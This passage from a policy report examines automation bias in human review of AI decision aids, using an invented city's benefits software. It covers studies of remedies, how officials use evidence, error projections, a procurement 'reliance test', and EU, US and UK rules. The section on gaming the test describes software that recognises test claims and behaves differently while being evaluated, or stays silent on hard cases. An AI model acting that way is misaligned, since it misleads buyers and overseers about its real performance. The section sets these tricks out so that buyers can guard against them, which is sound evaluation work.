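(The figures for experiment 2 are averages of two versions of the task.)

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third its effect while the AI was on was small enough to be due to chance. Combined, the two experiments show a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 16. Warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors on these images as people who never had the AI.

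Two of the paper's conclusions go further than its comparisons support. It recommends stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, because only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. It also concludes from the third experiment that the warning protected people from inheriting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the no-aid group after the AI was turned off. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

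The warnings did not noticeably reduce the use of good advice. On the hardest images that the AI got right, warned and unwarned participants in the second experiment both made errors about 6 per cent of the time. In the third, the rates were 5 and 3 per cent. However, people with no AI got 87 per cent of these images right, so rejecting the advice could not have added many errors. A warning may do more harm when the aid uses information that the reviewer can't easily see, as with the Lahore physicians.

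These participants did not seem to over-trust the AI. In the first experiment, those told nothing about its accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, and the true figure was 17 per cent. A warning that only corrected beliefs about accuracy would therefore have had little to correct. The warning may instead work by prompting people to look at the image before accepting the label.

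### Choosing a remedy to test

No remedy in these experiments removed over-reliance, and few researchers measured what their remedy cost.

| Remedy | Effect on errors | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | Fewer commission errors, no detectable change in omission errors | Training time; effect on right advice not reported |
| "Verify" prompt or a second person | No detectable change in either error | A second person's working time |
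| Accuracy figure with a coloured signal | Better diagnostic scores overall | Effects on time and on right advice unclear |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Fewer commission errors in some experiments, no change in others | Frustration, duplicated work and possibly some lost good advice |
| Explanations | Help when they make checking quick; can make wrong answers more persuasive | No clear loss of good advice |
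| Warning about errors | Fewer commission errors in some experiments | A few seconds; no visible loss of good advice on an easy task |

Paying for accuracy also made people more careful in Marcoccia's experiments, but an employer can seldom tell soon enough which decisions were right.

Most remedies address omission errors less well than commission errors, because they act on a recommendation that the reviewer can see. For an aid that stays silent when it finds nothing, an experimenter could test whether having reviewers check the underlying data on a schedule, without a prompt from the aid, reduces omission errors.

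The city's aid makes a recommendation on every claim, so the city can concentrate on commission errors. The link to the source document is a good remedy to test first, because it makes checking easier without encouraging general suspicion. The city should repeat the test after reviewers have used the link for some weeks, because a remedy's effect may fade with repeated use. Vicente and Matute's online participants saw a warning once, at the start of a task that took about 14 minutes, but a reviewer who sees the same warning every morning may soon stop reading it.

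## Presenting the results to people who must decide

Officials who decide whether to buy an aid, or what safeguards it needs, have seldom run an experiment and may read only half a page about one. Studies of how officials respond to evidence have mostly used evidence about social programmes and letters to taxpayers.

### How officials take in research

Officials want research results and sometimes act on them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how well a programme for young children would work in their own municipality. They could then get the findings of a real evaluation by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more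 for larger studies and changed their estimates more after seeing them, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

The second experiment measured what municipalities did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were using such letters, and attending the session raised the rate by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, it raised the rate by about 4 points among all those invited. The letters were cheap and simple, and the researchers acknowledge that recommending them without any evidence might have worked as well.

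Officials may also misread the evidence they get. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw results randomly chosen to be better or worse than they expected, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, although this result was significant in only some analyses.

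In the researchers' simulation, a typical participant who had read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the evidence justified 4.1. The range of effects they considered likely would be 31 per cent too narrow. Participants still took some account of uncertainty. When they divided money between programmes, wide confidence intervals lowered the share they gave to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points. They also responded more sensibly to a sample size than to the equivalent confidence interval, so an experimenter should report both.

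A preference for good news would matter in the city's trial, because the results contain both good and bad news. A purchaser who hopes to save money may accept the overall gain and discount the errors that the aid causes. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of such a preference among Brazilian officials, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

The size of an effect also influences officials less than it should, at least when they judge one programme at a time. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for each of six imaginary programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of outcome they improved. A 1 per cent increase in impact raised the employees' valuations by 0.33 per cent, and those of 500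 members of the public by 0.21 per cent. If valuations had been proportional to impact, they would have risen by 1 per cent.

*Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, covers 192 employees and reports that doubling a programme's impact raised its value by 33 per cent. If the elasticity of 0.33 holds for large changes as well as small ones, doubling the impact would raise the value by only about 26 per cent.

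Two changes in presentation helped. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the employees' response from 0.33 to 0.59, and adding a calculation of the yearly cost per person affected raised it to 0.53, even though the employees already had all the numbers for that calculation. Some of their insensitivity may reflect what they value, such as the prestige of launching something new, but that would not explain why presentation alone changed their answers.

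Even officials who understand a result may not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities tested new or reworded letters and emails to residents. The cities later used the tested idea in 27 per cent of cases. A brief with the same title (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that cities adopted 10 of the 33 ideas that clearly worked and 4 of the 16 whose measured effect was zero or negative. With so few trials, the researchers could have missed an effect of good evidence on adoption as large as 30 percentage points.

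Whether the city was already sending the message was a much better predictor of adoption. Cities kept changes to existing messages in 14 of 21 cases, but kept new messages in only 6 of 52. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to organisational inertia. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made such changes a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful measures.

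Officials also seem to give little weight to how researchers got their results. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees tables comparing imaginary programmes on 15 features. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and having 5,000 participants rather than 20 added 3.2. Employees also tended to assume that programmes with large effects had better research behind them. Fewer than 1 per cent of the employees in the original sample responded, so those who did may not be typical. But Nakajima (2021) also found that US education officials had no preference for experiments over observational studies, though they preferred larger studies.

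Purchasers and regulators may give a supplier's account of one satisfied customer as much weight as a randomised trial. The experimenter should explain in a sentence what the group that worked without the automated aid shows, because the word "randomised" does not explain this.

None of these experiments tested a warning about a product, and the closest is a study of attention. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. Both kinds raised engagement by about 30 per cent compared with an email that only described the think tank. Engagement meant following a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, so the study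 does not show what legislators learned or decided. A briefing for the city could reasonably open with the wrongful arrest in Fargo, but it would still need the trial's figures to show how often reviewers miss mistakes.

The findings on how officials read evidence probably apply to warnings too, since people are unlikely to read a confidence interval differently when it concerns software. The findings on adoption are a weaker guide, because the Brazilian mayors and the US cities were deciding whether to do something cheap and helpful, while a purchaser who heeds a warning may have to delay a project or pay for more checks. Inertia would make it hard to stop a purchase already under way. Adding the trial's results to a form that purchasing staff already complete should be easier.

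### From 40 claims to 10,000

A purchaser may find it hard to use a result such as "a 30-point rise in the error rate when the aid is wrong". Counts are easier to compare. Suppose the invented city handles 10,000 claims and the aid is wrong on 500 of them, which is 5 per cent rather than the trial's 20 per cent. The table applies the trial's error rates to those claims and includes the two remedies the city tested.

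| Who decides | Errors on the 500 claims the aid gets wrong | Errors on the 9,500 it gets right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers with the aid | 250 | 760 | 1,010 |
| Reviewers with the aid and a warning | 150 | 1,805 | 1,955 |
| Reviewers with the aid and a link to the source | 175 | 760 | 935 |
| The aid alone | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The main argument for buying the aid is that reviewers would make 990 fewer errors with it than they do now. It would prevent 1,140 errors on the claims it gets right and cause 150 on the claims it gets wrong.

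Those 150 matter even to a buyer who is happy with the total. Reviewers would catch only half of the aid's mistakes, so the city should not assure claimants that a person will correct those mistakes.

Giving both counts avoids the exaggeration that percentages would allow. A supplier could truthfully say that the aid cuts errors by half, and a critic that it raises errors by 150 per cent on the claims it gets wrong. In the experiment by Spohn and colleagues, officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme when a large effect was described as a percentage change rather than in percentage points.

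The aid stops being useful when the errors it causes equal the errors it prevents. If p is the share of claims it gets wrong, that happens when

30 × p = 12 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 29 per cent. The aid could therefore be wrong more than five times as often as expected before the city would do better without it. But this margin assumes that reviewers would follow a bad aid as readily as a good one.

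The last row of the table is awkward for anyone who sees human review as a safeguard. The aid alone would be right on 95 per cent of claims, but reviewers using it would be right on only 89.9 per cent, because they would correct 250 of its mistakes and overrule it 760 times when it was right. A supplier could use these figures to argue for removing the reviewers.

In the trial, by contrast, reviewers using the aid were right on 83.6 per cent of claims and the aid alone on 80 per cent, because the trial contained more mistakes to catch. If reviewers continue to catch mistakes and overrule correct answers at the same rates, checking reduces errors only if the aid is wrong on more than about 14 per cent of claims. If the city isn't sure that the aid's error rate is 5 per cent, perhaps because the supplier measured it on another city's claims, it has good reason to keep the reviewers. Reviewers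 may also help in ways the trial did not measure, such as by noticing that the aid does not reflect a change in the rules.

Checking can also be worthwhile if the aid's mistakes are especially harmful. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, checking is worthwhile when letting one of its mistakes through does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the aid.

At this scale, the warning prevents 100 errors but causes 1,045, which wipes out nearly all of the aid's benefit. The link prevents 75 errors. If it adds two minutes to every claim, it takes about 333 hours of work, or nearly four and a half hours for each error prevented. A purchaser can compare that with the cost of an appeal. Toma and Bell's results suggest that officials will judge such options better if they see them in one table with the cost already worked out.

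### Where the projection could fail

Reviewers may become less vigilant when one recommendation in 20 is wrong instead of one in five. Suppose they can still tell good recommendations from bad as well as they did in the trial, but become more trusting and reject only 2 per cent of the correct ones. They would then let through about 370 of the aid's 500 mistakes and reject 190 of its correct recommendations. Their total would fall from 1,010 errors to about 560, even though they would catch far fewer of the aid's mistakes. The city therefore cannot use the total to check whether its reviewers remain alert.

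The projection also counts every error as equally harmful. The overall gain over reviewers working alone disappears if an error on a claim that the aid gets wrong does 7.6 times as much harm as any other error. In the trial, where the aid was wrong more often, the gain would disappear at 1.6 times.

The aid's mistakes may also be concentrated in one group of claimants. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants have irregular earnings and that 300 of the aid's 500 mistakes concern them. Reviewers would make 206 errors on their claims with the aid, compared with 200 without it. On the other 9,000 claims, errors would fall from 1,800 to 804. The total would not show that only the group with regular earnings benefited.

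Finally, counts can look more exact than the percentages behind them. Under the earlier assumptions about how much reviewers and claims vary, applied to all 40 claims, the 12-point benefit on claims that the aid gets right has a margin of error of about 11 points. Across 9,500 claims, that margin is about 1,000 errors, so the 95 per cent interval for the saving of 990 runs from roughly zero to 2,000. The interval for the 150 extra errors runs from about 55 to 245, so the trial gives firmer evidence that reviewers follow the aid's mistakes than that the aid reduces errors overall.

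### A half-page statement

The city's decision makers need the main counts, the comparison, the uncertainty and the limits on one page. The following statement is part of the invented example.

> **Should the city buy the housing-benefit software?** Sixty reviewers judged the same 40 past claims, for which we knew the right decisions. We randomly chose half of them to see the software's recommendations, while the others worked without it to show how many errors reviewers make anyway. If the software is wrong on 500 of every 10,000 claims, we expect reviewers to make about **1,010 errors with it and 2,000 without it**. On the 500 claims that it gets wrong, we expect **250 errors with it and 100 without it**. The software alone would make 500 errors, but nobody would correct any of them. These estimates are uncertain because we tested only 30 reviewers in each group and 40 claims. The software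 might prevent almost no errors overall, or as many as 2,000, and would probably cause between 55 and 245 extra errors on the claims that it gets wrong. The figure of 500 comes from the supplier, and we have not checked it on our own claims. We also do not know whether reviewers will check less carefully after months of use, or whether some groups of claimants will suffer more of the errors. Linking each recommendation to its source document might prevent another 75 errors.

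The second paragraph gives the good and bad news in the same form, so that a reader looking to quote one also sees the other. The statement avoids the terms "automation bias" and "commission error", which the reader doesn't need to decide. It ends with something the city can do. If the supplier's product already displays links, the city can ask for this without setting up anything new.

### What a retelling keeps

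Most people who hear about a trial hear about it secondhand. Aviation Today's account of Skitka's flight simulator experiment shows how results can change when they are retold.

The article describes much of the design correctly, including the warning to students that the computer could fail. It also gives the correct error rates for the events on which the computer failed, and its opening presents the danger as limited to "certain situations".

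But it leaves out the aided group's better overall score and doesn't mention that each error rate came from only six of the 100 events, so a reader cannot tell that the failures were a small part of the task.

The article also makes a comparison that the experiment could not support. It states that students who received false prompts had a far lower success rate than students who used instruments alone, but the instruments-only group had no false prompts to follow, a limitation that Skitka acknowledged. The article then treats the gap as a reason for alarm about the design of modern cockpits, although the students were using a desktop simulator.

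The article also reports evidence from pilots. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message. Yet the same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. These results support the warning more directly than the student results do. The article gives no comparison group for these flights, but it cites the separate study in which crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine three times as often as pilots with paper checklists.

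The journalist left out the aid's benefit, as the abstract of the journal article had. Researchers can make such omissions less likely by stating the benefit and the harm in the same sentence of the abstract. Before sending out its statement, the city could also ask a colleague who knows nothing about the trial to read it and explain it to someone else from memory. If the second person learns about only the 990 fewer errors or only the 250 that get through, the statement needs rewriting.

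### Letting decision makers take the test

An experimenter can also let purchasers judge some of the claims from the experiment themselves. A purchaser who has just approved a wrong refusal may take the risk more seriously than one who has only read about it.

This approach has been tried, but there is little evidence of its effects. Pluribus News reports in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* that the founders of CivAI, a nonprofit, showed legislative staff in Sacramento how criminals can use AI for fraud and disinformation. The article quotes praise for the presentation as "a wake-up call", which shows that it made an impression but not that anyone judged the risks more accurately afterwards. Hopsø and Svanæs, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, designed a three-hour workshop in which lawmakers learn about AI and its biases through exercises. They piloted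 it with young politicians, a test too limited to show how it would affect experienced officials' decisions.

Trying a product can also reassure people. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI. Using it gave them a more positive view of the technology and did not make them feel more at risk. The experiment resembles a supplier's demonstration more than a test with seeded errors, because it was not designed to show them the AI's mistakes.

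One reason for caution is that people judge rare events differently depending on how they learn about them, a gap discussed in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021). In many experiments with simple gambles, people who read the odds give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn by trying give them too little, partly because they may never encounter one. If a city's managers each judged 20 claims with an aid that was wrong on 5 per cent, about 36 per cent of them would see no mistakes.

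Seeding more errors solves that problem, but a manager who happens to catch them all may conclude that careful people have nothing to worry about. If there are two errors and a manager has an even chance of catching each, this will happen one time in four. The organiser should therefore show the whole group's results. If 12 managers each see two errors, together they will miss about 12 of the 24, which is hard to dismiss as one person's carelessness.

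Managers who try the task in a demonstration may miss more errors than trained reviewers would. They also know that they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual. The organiser should show their results next to the reviewers' and explain that the demonstration contains more errors than real use would. The errors should be a random sample of those in the trial, because choosing the hardest ones would give the audience a false idea of the risk.

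The city could test whether a demonstration informs people or only alarms them. It would give all its managers the statement and choose half at random to take the test as well. A week later, it would ask everyone how many of the aid's 500 mistakes they expect reviewers to let through. The trial's estimate is 250, so if the managers who took the test answer 450 and those who only read the statement answer 260, the demonstration has made people more worried but less accurate.

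## Building a reliance test into a purchase

Evidence on reliance changes a purchase only if it reaches the right people before each decision. A city that has already signed a five-year contract can do little with a half-page statement about the software's mistakes.

| Stage | Evidence on reliance | What it can change | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the need | How many errors reviewers make now, and on which cases | Whether to buy an aid at all | Head of the service, budget holder |
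| Inviting bids | The planned reliance test and its pass mark | Who bids, and how they design the screen | Every supplier |
| Comparing bids | Trials with human users, with separate results for right and wrong output | Which products go on to a pilot | The panel that scores the bids |
| Piloting | A reliance test with the buyer's own staff | Whether to buy, ask for a redesign or stop | The person who approves the purchase, and the reviewers |
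| Signing | The pilot's results and their limits | Terms on updates, retesting and leaving | Contract lawyer, supplier |
| Renewing | A repeat of the test, and records of how often reviewers overrule the aid | Whether to renew, retrain staff or leave | Contract manager, budget holder |

Some purchases skip the early stages. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined 13 federal AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline and could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. A buyer can guard against both problems by requiring in every software contract that new AI features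 stay off until the buyer has tested them.

People outside purchasing may need the evidence. Guidance from the US Department of the Interior (2026) suggests involving lawyers, privacy officers and civil rights coordinators when the AI is "high-impact", a category that includes AI behind decisions on access to housing. In the invented city, a civil rights officer would want to know that 300 of the aid's 500 mistakes might affect claimants with irregular earnings.

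### What a supplier's accuracy figure leaves out

A supplier's accuracy figure normally describes the aid working alone, but the city needs to know how accurate reviewers' decisions are when they use it. Suppose the invented city compares two products. The first is right on 95 per cent of claims, and reviewers miss half of its mistakes. The second is right on 93 per cent, but its screen makes checking easier, and reviewers miss a fifth of its mistakes. With either product, reviewers reject 8 per cent of the correct recommendations. On 10,000 claims, they would make 1,010 errors with the first product and 884 with the second, even though the second is less accurate on its own.

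An accuracy figure can still help a buyer avoid bad products. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave 330 people recruited online 30 decisions each, on skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. All the good systems had a label showing high accuracy, but so did a third of the poor ones.

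The labels did not significantly change how often people handed decisions to a system, but they led people to choose poor systems less often. When three or six of the ten systems were poor, participants with labels got about one more answer in ten right than those without. When nine were poor, the labels did not significantly change scores. Three of those nine had the same high label as the only good system, so someone who chose by label had a one in four chance of picking the good one.

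Another 30 participants also learned the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. They handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, and as a result got about five fewer answers right out of 30. The experiment is a weak guide to purchasing panels, because participants chose for themselves, earned 10 pence per right answer and could not check an AI's answer after handing over a decision. Still, it suggests that disclosure can improve the choice of a product without ensuring that people use it sensibly.

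A purchaser therefore needs answers to some further questions:

- How often do our reviewers go wrong on these cases without the aid?
- How often do they let the aid's mistakes through, and how often do they reject its right answers?
- On whose cases did the supplier measure accuracy, and how accurate is the aid on ours?
- Which cases does it get wrong, and who suffers from those mistakes?
- What can a reviewer look at to check an answer, and how long does that take?
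- What has the supplier changed since it took these measurements?

The supplier can answer some of these from its records. The second needs a trial with people like the buyer's staff.

### Running the test

A **reliance test** is a trial that uses seeded errors to measure how often a particular product's intended users catch its mistakes. The invented city could run one in seven steps.

1. The city picks reviewers at random from the staff who will use the product. The supplier has no say in the choice.
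2. It runs the product on closed claims for which two experienced officers have agreed the right decision. If the product is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, the city needs about 800 to collect 40 mistakes. It can replace some of these with seeded errors of a kind that would do serious harm.
3. It gives each reviewer 40 claims, eight of which carry a wrong recommendation. The eight differ from reviewer to reviewer.
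4. It assigns half of the reviewers at random to judge the same claims without the aid.
5. It writes down the pass mark, the number of reviewers and the rule for deciding, and sends them to the supplier before the test begins.
6. It promises the reviewers in writing that managers will not see individual results or use the test in appraisals.
7. Reviewers do the test with their usual documents and time targets, on the version of the screen that the city intends to buy.

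The promise in step 6 has to cover the supplier too, because the supplier could otherwise blame a poor result on particular people. Reviewers should each be able to see their own answers privately, next to the right ones. In a team of four or five, even an average may reveal who missed what, so a small office should publish only results pooled with those of other offices.

The city requires reviewers to miss no more than 30 per cent of the aid's errors. Reviewers working without the aid get 20 per cent of the same claims wrong, so the limit allows 10 points more. The product would fail with or without a link to the source document, since reviewers missed 35 per cent of its errors with the link and 50 per cent in the first test, which had no link.

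The supplier then redesigns the screen so that the relevant passage of the document appears beside each recommendation. In a new test, 30 reviewers with the aid see eight errors each and miss 20 per cent. As before, similarity between each person's answers reduces the 240 answers to an effective sample of 100. The upper bound on the miss rate is

0.20 + 1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.266

or about 27 per cent, so the product passes. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the city only needs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is not too high, and does not mind if it is very low.

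If some mistakes are harder to catch than others, by as much as was assumed for the first trial, the bound rises to about 28 per cent with 40 different mistakes. If every reviewer had seen the same eight mistakes, the bound would be about 33 per cent and the same product would have failed.

The city also needs a limit on how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, say 15 per cent, which would rule out remedies like the stern warning. If reviewers still reject 8 per cent of correct recommendations with the new screen, they will make about 860 errors on 10,000 claims, compared with 1,010 before the redesign.

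### Passing or failing by chance

A small test can easily give the wrong result. The table shows a product's approximate chance of passing, depending on the share of its errors that reviewers would miss in the long run. The calculation assumes that each reviewer sees eight errors, and it treats all errors alike.

| Test | Product passes if | True miss rate 20% | True miss rate 30% | True miss rate 40% |
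|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviewers | Observed rate is 30% or less | 87% | 56% | 24% |
| 5 reviewers | Upper bound is 30% or less | 38% | 11% | 2% |
| 30 reviewers | Upper bound is 30% or less | 79% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 60 reviewers | Upper bound is 30% or less | 96% | 6% | Under 1% |

With five reviewers and no allowance for chance, a product whose errors reviewers miss 40 per cent of the time would pass about one test in four. Using the upper bound nearly removes that risk, but a good product then fails more often than it passes. Even with 30 reviewers, a product with a true miss rate of 20 per cent fails about one time in five. A supplier could fairly ask for a larger test, and the city should agree on its size before seeing any results.

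Repeated attempts also make a bad product more likely to pass. A product with a true miss rate of 30 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of passing a single test with 30 reviewers, but more than a one in four chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The city should therefore allow a retest only after a real change to the product, and count every attempt in its report. Each retest should use new claims and, if possible, new reviewers.

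### How a supplier could game the test

A product can meet the pass mark by making more mistakes, as long as reviewers catch the extra ones. Suppose reviewers miss 250 of a product's 500 mistakes. If the product made another 500 so obvious that everyone caught them, the miss rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. The city can close this loophole by also limiting the product's own error rate and the total number of wrong decisions.

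A supplier could also have the aid give no recommendation on hard claims. Reviewers might then assume nothing was wrong, and a test that counted only wrong recommendations would miss the resulting omission errors. The city should include those claims in the test and score them.

Other tricks depend on the supplier's access to the test. If its software can recognise the test claims, perhaps by their old dates, it can show warnings that ordinary claims would not get. A training session the day before could have a similar effect. The city can prevent this by keeping the claims secret, running the training itself and recording the exact version it tests. Later updates are harder to control, so the contract has to cover them.

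### What procurement rules and model contracts ask for

**European Union.** The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closest to providing for a reliance test. They require the supplier to test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The supplier must also enable the people overseeing the system to override it and remain aware of automation bias.

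Awareness is a weak requirement, because a supplier could argue that a warning on the screen meets it. The clauses set no limit on how many mistakes reviewers may miss, but a buyer could write its own limits in the annexes left blank for oversight measures and accuracy levels. The buyer may also audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and could use those audits to repeat the test.

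The clauses are a working document that buyers may adopt or ignore. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. The lighter version covers human oversight too, according to *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), a listing in the OECD's policy database. Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives little help with applying the clauses. The blank annexes support this complaint, since a small town would have to work out for itself what to write in them.

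**United States.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. According to GAO's summary of OMB's April 2025 guidance, agencies should test AI before awarding a contract and keep monitoring it afterwards. Independent evaluations should use data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resemble the cases the system will handle. A reliance test needs the same precautions. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) also tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

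The newest terms are in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run "automated assessments" of a language model and suspend its use at any time. Automated assessments have no human reviewers, so an agency that wants a reliance test should ask for one separately.

The clause also requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that makes the product markedly more biased, less safe or less accurate. To manage over-reliance, a buyer also needs to know about improvements, because reviewers may check a more accurate model less carefully. The buyer needs to know about new screen layouts too, since these can change how many mistakes reviewers catch even if the model stays the same.

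OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to give users of language models a way to report outputs that break its principles. These reports are useful, but they can include only outputs that somebody noticed.

**United Kingdom.** British guidance is organised by stage of purchase. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* refers public bodies to the government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement*, where the first stage includes finding the right expertise. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Procuring trust*, recommends starting from the government's newer AI Playbook. Under the Playbook, there should be meaningful human control at the right stages, and a reliance test would give a buyer evidence of whether its reviewers have that control.

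Whichever terms a buyer uses, a supplier may object that it is not responsible for how the buyer's staff perform. The objection is partly fair, because reviewers with too little time will miss errors whatever system they use. Comparing results with the no-aid group helps settle the dispute. If reviewers working alone do well on the same claims and those with the aid do badly, the fault lies with the product or the way the city uses it. Under a sensible contract, a failed test would lead first to a redesign and a retest, and then to the buyer's right to leave without a penalty.

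### Cost, delay and expertise

If each claim takes ten minutes, 60 reviewers judging 40 claims each need 400 hours. Two officers who each check 800 closed claims need another 267 hours, unless the city already has reliable answers from appeals or audits. If the test leads to the redesign, it prevents 150 errors in every 10,000 claims. Over the first 10,000 claims, that is about four and a half hours of testing per error prevented, and the figure falls as the city decides more claims. For a cheap product that a few people use for minor decisions, the test would not be worth running.

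A reliance test need not delay a purchase much if it is planned from the start. Each reviewer spends less than a day on the test, though preparing the claims may take weeks. Senior staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years, so a planned test would add little. One proposed a week before signing could delay the whole purchase.

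The most serious objection is that purchasers lack expertise. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical specialists. VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier when buying AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, a task much like the invented city's. If large federal departments have this trouble, a small town can hardly design a reliance test alone.

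Cities may also have trouble fitting a reliance test into their purchasing process. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) used interviews with city employees to reach the conclusion in its title. The interviews also covered AI tools that reach a city outside its usual purchasing process. Any test built into that process would miss those tools.

Shared testing would help with both cost and expertise. GSA already tests several AI models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, a platform that gives other agencies access to the models. Those tests measure the models' performance, but a shared body could test reliance in the same way. If ten towns each lent it six reviewers, it would have the 60 that the invented city used. It could also keep a secret stock of seeded errors, so that no town would have to prepare its own.

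A shared result would not apply perfectly to every town, because towns differ in their rules, training and workloads, so each could add a small local check. Testing five reviewers cannot confirm that a miss rate is below 30 per cent, but if the true rate in their office were 60 per cent, the observed rate would almost certainly be above 30. The EU model clauses make the buyer pay for any outside auditor it engages, which stops the supplier from choosing a lenient one but puts the cost on the town. If several towns share the fee, they can keep the auditor independent at a price each can afford.

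Shared testing also requires buyers to record what they learn, but GAO found that four large departments and agencies did not do so systematically. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, but did not document the problem. VA's health service dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. That comparison was the right test, but nobody wrote down the lessons for VA's other purchases in suicide prevention.

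A buyer with no shared test to join can still limit its risk by starting small. Managers of Maven, a US military programme that analyses images, told GAO that they gave several suppliers fairly small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. A town could buy one product on a six-month contract and make renewal depend on a reliance test.

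## Taking the evidence to regulators

A purchaser can use a reliance test to keep a product out of its own office, while a regulator can change the terms on which every provider sells such products. But the regulator needs evidence that holds for more than one city's staff and that fits the regulatory action. The examples below come from the invented city.

| Action | What the evidence has to show | Example |
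|---|---|---|
| Require a test | Reviewers catch far more mistakes with some products than with others | Reviewers missed 50 per cent of the aid's mistakes with the first screen and 20 per cent after the redesign |
| Set a standard | A method or limit works for many products and users | A 30 per cent limit on missed mistakes, if trials elsewhere support it |
| Demand a warning | The warning improves decisions overall | The stern warning would not qualify |
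| Restrict a claim | The claim is false, or leads people to believe something false | "A trained officer corrects any mistakes", when officers catch half |
| Refuse approval | This product does too much harm with its intended users | A product that fails again after a redesign |

A warning is the easiest of these to order but, as the city's stern warning showed, also easy to get wrong.

### The EU AI Act

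Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If the invented city were in the EU, its software would probably be high-risk, and three of the Act's articles would matter most.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

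Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. It does not expressly require them to state how often overseers catch the system's mistakes, which is the figure the city most needs.

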